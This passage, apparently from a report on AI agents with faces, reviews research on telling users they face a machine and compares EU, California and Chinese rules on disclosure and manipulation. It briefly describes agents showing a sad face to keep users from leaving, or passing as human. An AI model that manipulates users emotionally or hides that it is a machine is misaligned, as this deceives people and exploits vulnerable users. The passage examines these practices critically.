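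A common remedy is to tell users they are dealing with a machine. Babel and colleagues include this in a scale from 0 to 3, based on what a system claims about itself. At level 0, it claims no human qualities. At level 1, it has human-like features but reminds people that it is "just a robot". At level 2, it says things like "I believe in you!" and leaves users to draw their own conclusions. At level 3, it claims emotions or a self. They recommend level 1 for most uses and would allow level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide.

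CASA predicts that such reminders will change little. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues is a good test of this. Its comparison of labels uses the 334 of its 492 students who discussed personal topics. Half of these students believed their partner was human and half believed it was an AI, and in each half some partners were actually human and others were actually AI.

| Average result | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
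|---|---|---|
| Closeness at the end (1–9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Growth in closeness during the exchange | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Length of the student's answers, in words | 198 | 182 |
| Words classed as self-disclosing (%) | 34.1 | 34.1 |

The AI label reduced closeness by 0.45 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.84. Subtracting the growth from the final scores gives starting scores of about 2.96 and 2.69, so more than half of the gap (0.27 points) existed before the main exchange. The label seems to have made students feel less close at the start, but it did much less to stop them growing closer.

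The label didn't seem to make the students more guarded either. Their answers were about 8% shorter, but the share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people was the same. The software that counted these words can't distinguish a serious secret from a harmless remark, so students may have held back in ways it didn't detect. Still, designers shouldn't assume an AI label will protect users from revealing too much.

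The data don't quite establish the claim in the paper's title that the AI did better than people "only when labelled as human". The AI's advantage over human partners did not differ significantly between the two labels (*p* = 0.155), so chance could explain why it seemed to disappear under the AI label. Kleinert and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred an AI's responses to an emotional situation until they learned where the responses came from.

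These partners had no face, and the exchange lasted about 15 minutes. In the closest test with an embodied agent, a small 2012 experiment by Appel and colleagues, believing that the partner was a computer did not detectably change what people disclosed. Stein and Ohler's results suggest that knowing an agent is a machine can also make its empathy eerier.

Disclosure may work better when it is more specific. For example, the warning from Crolic's chatbot Jamie revealed that Jamie was a chatbot and also lowered customers' expectations of what it could do.

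A notice can correct only the belief it is about. Telling callers that they are talking to an AI largely keeps them from mistaking the avatar for a person. It doesn't reveal a hidden camera, so callers who know that the agent is an AI may still think it isn't watching them. If the agent looks sad when a user tries to leave, the notice may remove the belief that the agent is hurt but not the user's guilt about leaving, so the remedy is to change the face.

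Companies also have a reason to downplay the fact that their agents are machines. Babel and colleagues point to research that casts doubt on whether a robot that openly denies having agency can be an effective tutor or companion. If that is right, a company whose product depends on companionship will be tempted to tell users only once, in small print, that it is a machine.

### What the law requires

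The European Union's AI Act deals with disclosure in Article 50 and with manipulation in Article 5. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances.

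A provider might argue that a cartoon face makes it obvious that the user is talking to an AI, although a human operator can speak through a cartoon too. That argument would be hard to make for a photorealistic agent that half of callers mistake for a person. Breaching Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

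Three other duties in Article 50 can affect agents with faces. Providers must mark generated video and sound in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A caller can't see or hear a mark that only software can detect, so it can't replace the notice. Companies that use deepfakes, such as a generated copy of a real employee, must say so. Companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, which matters for any agent that infers a user's feelings from her face or voice to react to them.

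Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. An agent's sad goodbye might be covered if it draws an isolated teenager into serious dependence, but is unlikely to be if it only keeps a user awake for ten more minutes.

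The same article bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school tutoring agent that detects frustration in pupils' faces so that it can look sympathetic could therefore be illegal. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but these bans do not concern an agent's social cues.

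California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not. For users the operator knows are minors, the law as enacted also requires a reminder at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

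China has addressed the emotional relationship more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally through text, sound or video. Providers would have to tell users prominently that they are dealing with an AI, repeat this to those who show signs of dependence, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers could not use emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions, and companionship services would have to let users leave easily. Any version adopted since may differ.

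The table shows how far each set of rules covers the five cues. Separately, data protection law in Europe generally requires companies to tell people that they are being recorded, regardless of the agent's gaze.

| Cue | EU AI Act | California, Senate Bill 243 | China, draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze that shows the microphone is open | No rule on the gaze, but a notice if the system infers emotions | No | No rule on the gaze |
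| Averted eyes while the camera records | Partly: a notice if the system infers emotions, and a ban if the deception meets the test in Article 5 | No | No rule on the gaze, but limits on the use of interaction data |
| "Thinking" face during a delay | No, unless it helps the agent pass for a person | No, unless it helps the agent pass for a person | No specific rule |
| Sad face when the user leaves | Only if it meets the test in Article 5 | No, apart from the reminders for minors | Yes, if it manipulates the user or obstructs leaving |
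| Avatar that callers take for a person | Yes | Yes, for companion chatbots | Yes, for services that interact emotionally |

In the EU, the pension provider's agent would have to make clear to the widower that it is an AI, but could still say that it was deeply saddened. Senate Bill 243 would probably not apply, because the agent is used only for customer service. The Chinese draft might apply if a condolence counts as emotional interaction, but it would also let the agent offer one.
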